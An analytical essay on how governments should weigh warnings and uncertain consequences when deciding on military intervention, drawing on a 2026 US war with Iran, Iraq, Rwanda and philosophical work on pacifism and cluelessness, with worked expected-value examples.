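After the first ceasefire began, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought it was "simply too soon to tell" whether the United States had gained from the war. This is reasonable, since Iraq in May 2003 and Libya in 2012 both looked much better than they did two years later. Iran's government could still collapse or make concessions under the blockade. But waiting won't show what Iran would have done if it hadn't been attacked.

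Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence about who had judged better. Suppose the analysts gave the government a 15 percent chance of falling within a year, and Trump privately gave it 60 percent. The analysts then thought survival 85 percent likely, and Trump thought it 40 percent likely. If the government survives the year, someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should favour the analysts by about two to one, which isn't enough to prove that Trump's estimate was foolish.

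### Venezuela and other encouraging precedents

Eight weeks before the attack on Iran, American forces raided Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and flew him to New York for trial. The operation lasted a few hours. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over, kept most of the old government in place and began to cooperate with Washington.

Trump seems to have thought that something similar could happen in Iran. In interviews during the first week of the war, he cited Venezuela as a model and said he should have a role in choosing Iran's next leader. These interviews show how he understood the war once it had begun, but they are weaker evidence that Venezuela persuaded him to start it.

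The Venezuelan case was a misleading guide to Iran. The United States left Venezuela's government in power and bargained with the next person in line. In Iran it called on the public to overthrow the whole government, so the officials who survived had much less reason to bargain. Khamenei's successors also commanded forces that had defended the Islamic Republic for decades, and they could hurt the world economy by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a threat Venezuela could not match.

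But Venezuela was the latest of several precedents. When the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, many people feared a major war, but Iran responded with missiles that killed no Americans. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's response was again limited, and a ceasefire followed within days. Ewers and Tabatabai suggest that Trump may have expected a similar outcome from the 2026 attack. Jackson adds that both Trump and Netanyahu thought Iran's recent defeats had left its government exposed. The government had also faced large protests in December 2025 and January 2026.

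Trump had therefore heard alarming predictions before, gone ahead, and seen them proved wrong, so he had some reason to give the next ones less weight. But he was mistaken to treat the cases as alike, because the stakes for Iran's leaders were so different. In 2020 and 2025 the leaders could hold back and expect to stay in power, but by 2026 their enemies had announced that they wanted the government gone, so holding back would no longer keep the leaders safe.

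Jackson draws on earlier cases, including the 1956 Suez crisis, Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon and the removal of Saddam. He argues that leaders in these cases confused military strength with the ability to produce a political result, and put too much faith in removing one man. His argument describes the thinking behind the 2026 attack fairly well. But he chose his five cases because they illustrate these misjudgements, so they can't show how often leaders who think this way are right.

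### Warnings that failed

People who remember only the accurate warnings about Iraq will overrate warnings in general. Before the 1991 war over Kuwait, the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, predicted that about 10,000 Americans would die, but about 150 died in battle. On 31 October 2001 the *New York Times* journalist R. W. Apple asked whether Afghanistan was becoming another Vietnam. His worry looked wrong when the Taliban lost Kabul two weeks later, but much better founded after they retook the city in 2021.

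Some warnings about Iraq in 2003 were also wrong. The Joint Intelligence Committee thought al-Qaeda's sympathisers might well attempt chemical or biological attacks in the Gulf if war came. No such attack occurred during the invasion, though insurgents in Iraq later put chlorine in truck bombs. The American analysts feared that Saddam might use chemical weapons, blow up dams and burn the oil wells. Apart from a few burning wells, none of this happened. They were too optimistic in thinking that the extra terrorist threat from the war would fade within three to five years, as it had not faded by 2007.

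The value of a warning depends on how often people give the same warning before wars that go well. Suppose 30 percent of interventions of some kind end in disaster. One group of advisers warns before 90 percent of the disasters, but also before 70 percent of the interventions that turn out fine. When this group gives a warning, the chance of disaster is

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.36

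The first group's warning raises the risk of disaster from 30 to 36 percent, which would hardly change anyone's decision. A more selective group warns before only 60 percent of disasters and 15 percent of other interventions, so its warning raises the risk to 63 percent. The first group will look better after a disaster because it predicted nearly all of them, but the second group gives a leader far more information.

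Leaders rarely have records like these, but they can notice whether an adviser ever predicts good news. The National Intelligence Council told officials that Iraq would probably not break up, that Iraqis had repaired their infrastructure quickly after earlier wars, and that oil would make the economy easier to rebuild than the political system. Analysts who only wanted to stop the war would probably have left these points out, so the council's warnings deserved more weight than those of someone who had opposed every war since Vietnam.

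A leader can also identify what a warning assumes and check whether it is true. In 1991 the highest casualty forecasts assumed that Iraqi soldiers would fight hard from their trenches. The coalition bombed them for more than five weeks before it sent in ground troops, and many Iraqis deserted or surrendered, so commanders had some evidence against that assumption before they took the greatest risk. In 2003 the warning about violence between Iraqis depended on whether anyone would keep order after Saddam's police disappeared. An official could have asked in February which units had that job. The looting of Baghdad in April showed that no unit had properly prepared for it.

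The forecast that Iran's government would survive depended largely on its security forces staying loyal. They had killed and arrested protesters only weeks before the attack. This did not prove that they would hold together under bombing, but it was better evidence about Iran than anything that had happened in Caracas.

These checks would not have caught every error. For example, there were good reasons to expect Hezbollah to fight hard, and a careful leader might well have believed it would. But the checks required no hindsight, and they would have favoured the main warnings about Iraq over the casualty forecasts of 1991.

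### Why organisations lose what they know

Analysts who knew Iraq well wrote the January 2003 papers, and three outside experts reviewed their draft. The people who carried out the occupation often knew much less. At the end of 2006, the American embassy in Baghdad had about 1,000 staff, of whom 33 spoke Arabic, six of them fluently, according to a bipartisan panel set up at the urging of Congress. An official who can't speak the local language depends on interpreters, exiles and politicians, who have their own reasons for describing the country in a particular way.

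The political scientist Séverine Autesserre found a similar problem among civilian peacebuilders, whom she studied for years in Congo and several other countries. In *Peaceland* (2014), she writes that aid agencies and the UN reward expertise in subjects such as elections or disarmament more than knowledge of a place. Their staff move to a new country every year or two, live behind walls and mostly socialise with one another. In earlier work on eastern Congo, she argued that diplomats attributed the violence to national and regional politics, and so neglected the local disputes over land and power that kept restarting it.

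Her interviews and observations are good evidence that this happens and that it makes projects worse, but they can't show how much violence better local knowledge would have prevented. UN peacekeeping reduces the risk of renewed war on average, even though many of its staff have the habits she describes, so some interventions can help without much local knowledge. A mission that watches a ceasefire line needs less local knowledge than one that tries to choose a country's new leaders. Local advice can also mislead. The Iraqi exiles who encouraged the 2003 invasion knew the country, but they wanted to return to it in power.

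The Afghanistan Papers are notes from interviews with more than 400 people involved in the American war in Afghanistan. A government watchdog collected them, and the *Washington Post* published them in 2019. Douglas Lute, a general who had coordinated the war from the White House, said that the United States had been "devoid of a fundamental understanding of Afghanistan". The economist Christopher Coyne, a critic of American intervention, sees evidence in the papers that planners in Washington lacked the detailed knowledge needed to rebuild a foreign society, and that their agencies rewarded them for spending money and reporting progress whether or not a project worked.

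The interviews strongly support the second part of this reading. Bob Crowley, an army colonel who had advised on strategy, said that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible". The interviews support the first part less fully, because they show that officials did not understand Afghanistan, while Coyne thinks no central planner could have understood it well enough. Longer postings and more language training would help if officials were merely ignorant, but if Coyne is right, these reforms would help only a little and governments should attempt less. The interviewers were also looking for lessons from a war that was going badly, so people had good reason to dwell on the mistakes.

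Before a war, officials who disagree may find it safer to keep quiet. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told Congress that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, publicly called such estimates "wildly off the mark", which could have discouraged other officers from speaking up. A government simulation in July 2002 had also found that changing Iraq's political system would need an extremely large American force for a long time. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry found that the cabinet never discussed the military options and that nobody properly challenged the intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

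Armed forces also plan most carefully for the part of a war that they control. In November 2001, Bush asked for a new plan to invade Iraq, but the Pentagon did not create an office to run the country after the invasion until January 2003. Several writers cited by Jackson argue that in 2026 neither the United States nor Israel had a plan for installing a new government in Tehran. Ewers and Tabatabai think that staff cuts and contempt for expert advice in Washington help explain why the war seemed to lack clear political aims. American planners had rehearsed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz for decades, but their government was not ready when Iran closed it.

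## How to decide when the consequences are uncertain

Even a government that weighs every warning carefully has to decide whether to intervene without knowing how the war will go. Several writers think this uncertainty is itself a reason to stay out.

### Arguments for restraint

The economist Bryan Caplan made the simplest of these arguments on the website Econlib (2010). It has three premises:

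- The immediate costs of war are awful.
- Its long-run benefits are highly uncertain.
- A war is justified only if its long-run benefits are substantially larger than its short-run costs.

In *The Brief Case for Pacifism*, Caplan (2022) concludes that governments should in practice be pacifist, based on what he describes as two empirical premises and one moral premise. He accepts that some wars turn out well, and thinks the Second World War arguably brought decades of peace. But he doubts that anyone can pick out such wars beforehand, and cites Tetlock's evidence that experts are overconfident.

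The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *In Praise of Passivity* (2012) that governments should usually leave social problems alone because nobody understands society well enough to fix them. He draws an analogy with the death of George Washington, whose respected doctors treated his throat infection in 1799 by draining more than half of his blood. Huemer argues that most large changes to a complex mechanism damage it, so people who try to repair one they don't understand will usually do harm. He is mostly writing about domestic laws, such as bans on drugs, but governments generally understand foreign countries even less well than their own. He places a heavy burden of proof on government action but makes an exception for policies that nearly all experts support.

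Christopher Coyne bases his doubts about the planners in Afghanistan on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary information is scattered among millions of people. Coyne argues that rebuilding a failed state likewise depends on local knowledge that people often can't put into words. As Mises Wire summarises it, policymakers may know what outcome they want without knowing how to bring it about, and weapons and money don't give them that knowledge.

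The philosopher Bas van der Vossen thinks a government should judge an intervention by its chance of success at the time of the attack, not by good intentions. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Humanitarian non-intervention* (2017), he argues that this chance is usually very low because interveners have conflicting aims and know too little, and because elected leaders choose what is easiest to sell to voters. He wants a presumption against intervention that only clear exceptions can override. He would rather governments open their borders to people fleeing violence, since people can move more easily than outsiders can reform a country's institutions.

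### How far these arguments reach

Caplan's first premise is true of most wars but not of every intervention. A few hundred observers monitoring a ceasefire don't kill anyone, so his argument hardly applies to them.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Caplan paid too little attention to time and place. In a passage quoted in anotherpanacea's *Caplan's Pacifism* (2011), Cowen suggested that pacifism might have served England better in 1914, but probably not in 1939. Caplan replied on Econlib (2011) that it is hard to know which situation one is in, and that hindsight is no help. This is a good reply about 1914 but a less convincing one about 1939, when Germany had already taken over Austria and most of Czechoslovakia and had just invaded Poland. Britain could foresee danger over the next two years without having to forecast the next fifty.

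Huemer's comparison with medicine depends on how much the doctor knows. An essay on Econlib uses the same comparison against people who say that an intervention's unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad. It replies that nobody would accept that reasoning from an untrained person about to give a patient an unidentified drug. But one of Washington's doctors, Elisha Dick, opposed the last bleeding and proposed cutting a hole in Washington's windpipe so he could breathe. The older doctors refused, and the operation might have saved him. The right lesson may be to ask what evidence supports a particular treatment. By that standard, peacekeeping after a ceasefire has a fairly good record and imposing a new government has a poor one.

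Coyne's argument is strongest against attempts to rebuild a country's institutions, which require much more local knowledge than stopping a militia at a bridge. Hayek was also comparing planners with markets, where prices put scattered knowledge to use, but in a civil war the alternative to a foreign planner may be a local commander who uses his knowledge of the area to find his victims.

Van der Vossen claims that interventions rarely succeed. This claim is hard to test because outsiders tend to enter the worst wars, and it does not fit the record of peacekeeping. His proposal to open borders would help many people, and a government could adopt it whether or not it intervened. But it would have done little for people in Rwanda in 1994 who could not reach a border.

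### Rwanda and the effects of staying out

On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Within hours Hutu extremists began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu, and in about 100 days they killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people. Militias put up roadblocks and checked identity cards, which recorded whether the holder was Tutsi.

A UN force of about 2,500 was already in the country. In January its commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had passed on an informant's warning that militias could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. His superiors in New York refused to let him seize the militias' weapons. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent. The Security Council voted on 21 April to reduce the force to 270. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in one battle in Somalia six months earlier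 and did not want another African mission.

Dallaire believed that 5,000 well-equipped troops could have stopped most of the killing. Scott Feil, an American army officer, agreed in a 1998 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. He estimated that such a force could have saved about half a million people if it had arrived within two weeks of the president's death.

Alan Kuperman disputed this in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001). He argued that President Clinton could not have known until about 20 April that a nationwide genocide was under way, and that flying a large force into a landlocked country would then have taken weeks. By 20 April, perhaps half of the eventual Tutsi victims were already dead. He estimated that even the largest practicable intervention would have saved about 125,000 of the 500,000 Tutsi who died, and that a minimal one, relying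 mostly on aircraft, would have saved about 75,000. He thought reinforcing the UN force before April would have had a much better chance.

Alison Des Forges, a historian who investigated the genocide for Human Rights Watch, replied that Western officials had known enough much earlier. She also thought the killing depended on orders from the capital, so a modest force there could have slowed it across the country. About 1,000 French, Belgian and Italian soldiers flew in during the first week, but they evacuated foreigners and left.

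Kuperman is persuasive about how long a large airlift would have taken, but his estimates don't show that staying out was the better choice. Saving 75,000 people would have been an enormous achievement, and it is hard to believe that the intervention would have killed nearly that many in its first months.

Staying out also had effects that few people foresaw. Tutsi-led rebels won the war in July, and about two million Rwandans fled abroad. Many of the killers went with them to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), where they controlled refugee camps and raided Rwanda. Rwanda invaded Zaire in 1996 to break up the camps and remove its ruler, and the wars that followed may have killed millions of people, mostly through hunger and disease. An early intervention might have prevented all this, or it might have halted the fighting while the extremists still held part of the country and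 led to a different regional war.

The distant future is uncertain whether or not a country intervenes. During the debate over Libya in 2011, the economist Adam Martin listed things he wished he knew, including why the intervention should be expected to save more lives than it took (Bet On It's *Applied Ignorance*). He could have written a similar list about not intervening.

If the distant effects of intervening and of staying out are equally hard to predict, the decision should depend on the nearer effects. In Iraq in 2003, an invasion was certain to kill people soon, no massacre was under way, and many of the promised benefits were years off. In Rwanda, the massacre had already begun. Caplan's argument is therefore strong against wars that a government justifies by distant benefits, but much weaker against intervening to rescue people from a massacre.

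### Doing harm and allowing it

Caplan and Huemer could accept that both choices are uncertain and still favour staying out, because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Huemer imagines seeing a woman at a bus stop about to take a pill. He would be responsible for what happened if he threw her pills away and she needed them for her heart, but not if he left her alone and they turned out to be poison. Intervention therefore needs stronger evidence than doing nothing.

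A reader commenting on Econlib (2011) pointed out that Caplan treats inaction as the default, which people who see no moral difference between acting and holding back will not accept. This default is a moral premise that no forecast can confirm or refute, so two ministers could agree on every probability and still disagree about going to war.

Caplan infers that a war must save more than five innocent people for each one it kills, because almost everyone thinks it wrong to murder one person and use the organs to save five others. But most people who reject the murder would also reject it if the organs saved six people, or sixty, because they object to using someone in this way. The number five comes only from the example. Most people also think it permissible to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. Civilians who die in an air strike on a tank column are more like the person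 on the tram line, since the attackers do not use their deaths to achieve anything.

Another Econlib reader offered a different comparison. A terrorist holds 30 hostages and will kill 25 of them, chosen at random, if the police wait. If the police storm the building, 20 will die. The raid doubles each hostage's chance of survival from one in six to one in three, so every hostage has a reason to want it. This seems closer than the organ example to the position of people facing a massacre. But the comparison fits only when the people an intervention endangers are the people it might save. The air campaign in Libya also endangered people in Mali, who had nothing to gain from it.

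Fernando Tesón defends intervention against van der Vossen in their book, *Debating Humanitarian Intervention* (2017). According to the review in E-International Relations, he argues that a just cause for humanitarian intervention is the same as a just cause for revolution. If Libyans had the right to overthrow Gaddafi, sovereignty did not protect him from foreigners who helped them. Tesón still requires the harm to be proportionate, but thinks side effects should count for less when the cause is more important.

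He makes a good case that sovereignty doesn't protect a tyrant from intervention. But foreigners who share the rebels' cause may still be less likely than the rebels to build a government that people accept, as the record of foreign-imposed regime change shows. It is also unclear why a more important cause in Libya should make deaths in Mali count for less.

Someone who will be killed unless he rebels is perhaps permitted to rebel even if doing so sets off a war next door. Some philosophers argue that a foreign helper can act on his behalf with the same permission, much as a bodyguard can. But when a government sends aircraft, its own survival is not at stake, and it normally has no duty to put Libyans before Malians. If it armed the tyrant, however, it owes his victims more than it owes other foreigners.

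### When unknown effects cancel

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised a more radical doubt about judging actions by their consequences, which philosophers call the problem of cluelessness. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action can have effects on this scale, because even a short delay can change which children people conceive, and those children then affect others. Lenman argued that if the effects we can foresee are only a tiny part of the total, we can learn hardly anything from them about which action is best.

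Greaves accepts in *Cluelessness* that nobody can know which of two actions will turn out better. Their unseen effects need not fade with time, and they probably won't cancel out. Similarly, a gambler who wins $1 for each head and loses $1 for each tail will typically be about $100 up or down after 10,000 tosses, and about $1,000 up or down after a million.

However, the gambler's expected winnings are zero throughout, and Greaves thinks the same is true of many unseen effects. Helping an old woman across the road might lead, through a series of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her to cross alone. We have no reason to think the dictator more likely in one case than the other, so we should give both the same probability, and the two possibilities cancel exactly in the expected value. Only the foreseeable effects remain, so we should help her.

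Lenman objects that it is unsafe to treat possibilities as equally likely just because the evidence favours neither. If we know nothing about the next book someone will take from a shelf, we would give red a probability of one half if we divided the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we listed ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle has limits but clearly works in some cases, such as a coin toss or the old woman at the roadside.

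Greaves is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are serious reasons on both sides and no symmetry between them. Her example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which may increase the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Because the arguments are of different kinds, nothing guarantees that they balance.

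For many of the hardest questions about intervention, we have reasons to expect opposing effects and no good way to weigh them. For example, the rescue of Benghazi may have encouraged rebels elsewhere to expect help, but it may also have made other rulers more cautious about threatening their people.

The distinction also helps in judging an adviser's objections. If an adviser says a war might somehow lead to another Hitler, that is no reason to stay out, because staying out might do so too. But a warning that Gaddafi's soldiers will take their weapons home to Mali should count in the decision, because this is more likely to happen if his government falls.

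### A decision that turns on an unknowable number

Suppose an intervention will kill 5,000 people. It has a 0.33 chance of preventing a massacre of 50,000. Separately, it has a chance *q* of starting a war in a neighbouring country that kills 30,000. After subtracting the expected deaths next door, the expected number of lives it saves is

0.33 × 50,000 − 30,000*q* = 16,500 − 30,000*q*

If *q* is 0.30, this comes to 7,500, which is more than the 5,000 people the intervention kills. If *q* is 0.40, it comes to only 4,500. It equals 5,000 when *q* is about 0.38.

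No forecaster can reliably tell a *q* of 0.30 from one of 0.40, because there are too few comparable interventions to learn from.

Greaves considers representing this sort of ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence allows any value of *q* from 0.30 to 0.40. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better at every value in the range, so the government may either intervene or stay out. Under a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better at any value. Neither option is then permissible, even though the government has to choose one. A government that took the midpoint, 0.35, would expect intervention to save a net 1,000 lives and would intervene. Greaves allows that choosing a single number may be the right approach after all.

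The average also hides how varied the results could be. With *q* at 0.30, and the two risks independent, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Massacre prevented, no war next door | 0.231 | 45,000 |
| Massacre prevented, war next door | 0.099 | 15,000 |
| Massacre not prevented, no war next door | 0.469 | −5,000 |
| Massacre not prevented, war next door | 0.201 | −35,000 |

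The intervention saves 2,500 more lives than it takes on average, but it has a 67 percent chance of doing more harm than good. People who accept these probabilities could still disagree about whether to intervene. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible on average would go ahead. Van der Vossen would presumably refuse, since success is unlikely. Caplan would refuse even if there were no risk to the neighbouring country, because the intervention would save only 3.3 people for each one it killed.

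Other decisions are much less sensitive to *q*. If the chance of preventing the massacre were 0.80, the intervention would save 40,000 people on average, and it would be worthwhile even if a war next door were certain. If the chance were 0.10, it would save only as many people as it killed, and any risk of another war would make it harmful. A government can use rough numbers to find out whether uncertainty about *q* matters. If it does, the government might do better to look for another option, such as protecting a few towns or guarding the neighbour's border, than to keep asking for a more precise forecast.

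### Recorded forecasts, local advice and small trials

Recording forecasts before a decision takes little effort, and good evidence supports it. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. The students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had happened. Officials who write nothing down will probably make the same mistake and learn less from their errors. But this evidence is about forecasts of events, and it is much less clear that keeping records improves forecasts of an intervention's effects.

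The evidence for relying on local people comes mainly from experience. Stewart and Knaus (2012), in *The Age of Intervention*, draw on years of work in places such as Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan. They advise interveners to learn a great deal about the place, set concrete goals and hand authority to local leaders as soon as possible. Knaus thinks that holding elections early helped Bosnia, and that the almost unlimited powers of its foreign administrators soon caused more problems than they solved. Many officials drew the opposite lessons from Bosnia, so that case alone can't show which view is right. An intervening government that hands power to local leaders quickly may be giving it to one side in the war.

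Small trials can provide the best evidence, but only about measures a government can try in one place and not another. In Afghanistan, Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov studied a programme that gave villages money for projects chosen by elected councils. Half of the 500 villages in the study, chosen at random, received the programme first. Villagers' attitudes towards the government improved, and violence fell in some areas, but not in those near the Pakistani border.

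A similar programme had the opposite effect in the Philippines. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston compared municipalities that were just poor enough to qualify with ones that narrowly missed out. Conflict deaths rose in the places that qualified, probably because insurgents attacked to stop the programme from succeeding. The result of a trial in one country is therefore weak evidence about another, and may not even hold in the next province. No trial can show what would happen if a foreign army removed the government.

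### Small steps and escalation

A small first step is useful if it reveals something and the government can still stop. In the example with *q* at 0.40, the full intervention causes 500 more deaths than it prevents on average. Suppose a first stage, which accounts for 500 of the 5,000 deaths and carries no risk to the neighbour, would show for certain whether the rest could prevent the massacre. If the government stops after bad news, the plan prevents about 10,600 more deaths than it causes on average. If it carries on half the time despite bad news, that gain falls to about 5,000. If it always carries on, the first stage makes no difference, and the expected result is again a net loss of 500 lives.

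Real first steps reveal much less than this, and they take time. If a government had spent three weeks on a first step in Rwanda, perhaps half of the victims would have been dead by the time it learned the result. Some steps also can't be undone. A state can recall its observers or lift sanctions, but it can't reliably recover weapons it has given to rebels, easily rebuild an army it has dissolved, or bring back a dead ruler.

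A small step can also make the next one harder to refuse. The United States had about 900 military advisers in South Vietnam at the end of 1960 and about 16,000 at the end of 1963. In March 1965 it landed 3,500 marines to guard an air base. By the end of that year it had about 184,000 troops there, and by 1968 more than half a million. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, according to *US military intervention abroad*. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Johnson in July 1965 that heavy casualties would begin "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the country would then feel it could not stop short of its full aims without humiliation.

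Psychologists have produced a similar effect in the laboratory. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between two parts of a company in a role-playing exercise. Students who had chosen which part to fund, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who learned that someone else had made the bad choice gave that part about $9 million. Presidents at war are in a very different position from these students, but they have much more reason to defend their earlier decisions.

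Stopping rules are meant to keep people from persisting with a failing policy. In an experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less into a failing project if they had set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change course if they missed it. There is much less evidence from real wars, where the people who set the rule can usually change it. Rory Stewart and Gerald Knaus observe that even when all the leaders accept that a policy has failed, withdrawal often seems impossible to organise. They blame this partly on the belief that failure is not an option.

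A badly chosen rule, such as a deadline for withdrawing troops, can also do harm. When American troops went to Bosnia in December 1995, President Clinton said they would stay for about a year. They were still there in 2004, and the war has not resumed. Leaving on time might have restarted it. In Afghanistan, President Obama announced in December 2009 that he would send 30,000 more troops and begin to withdraw them in July 2011. Critics objected that the Taliban now knew how long they had to wait.

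A rule based on results would avoid part of this problem. For example, a government might decide to withdraw unless the rebels' supply road is closed within six months, and share the rule privately with a parliamentary committee. If the road was still open by then and the government wanted to send more troops, the committee could demand an explanation. The government might have a good reason, since conditions change, but it would have to argue for the larger war before entering it.
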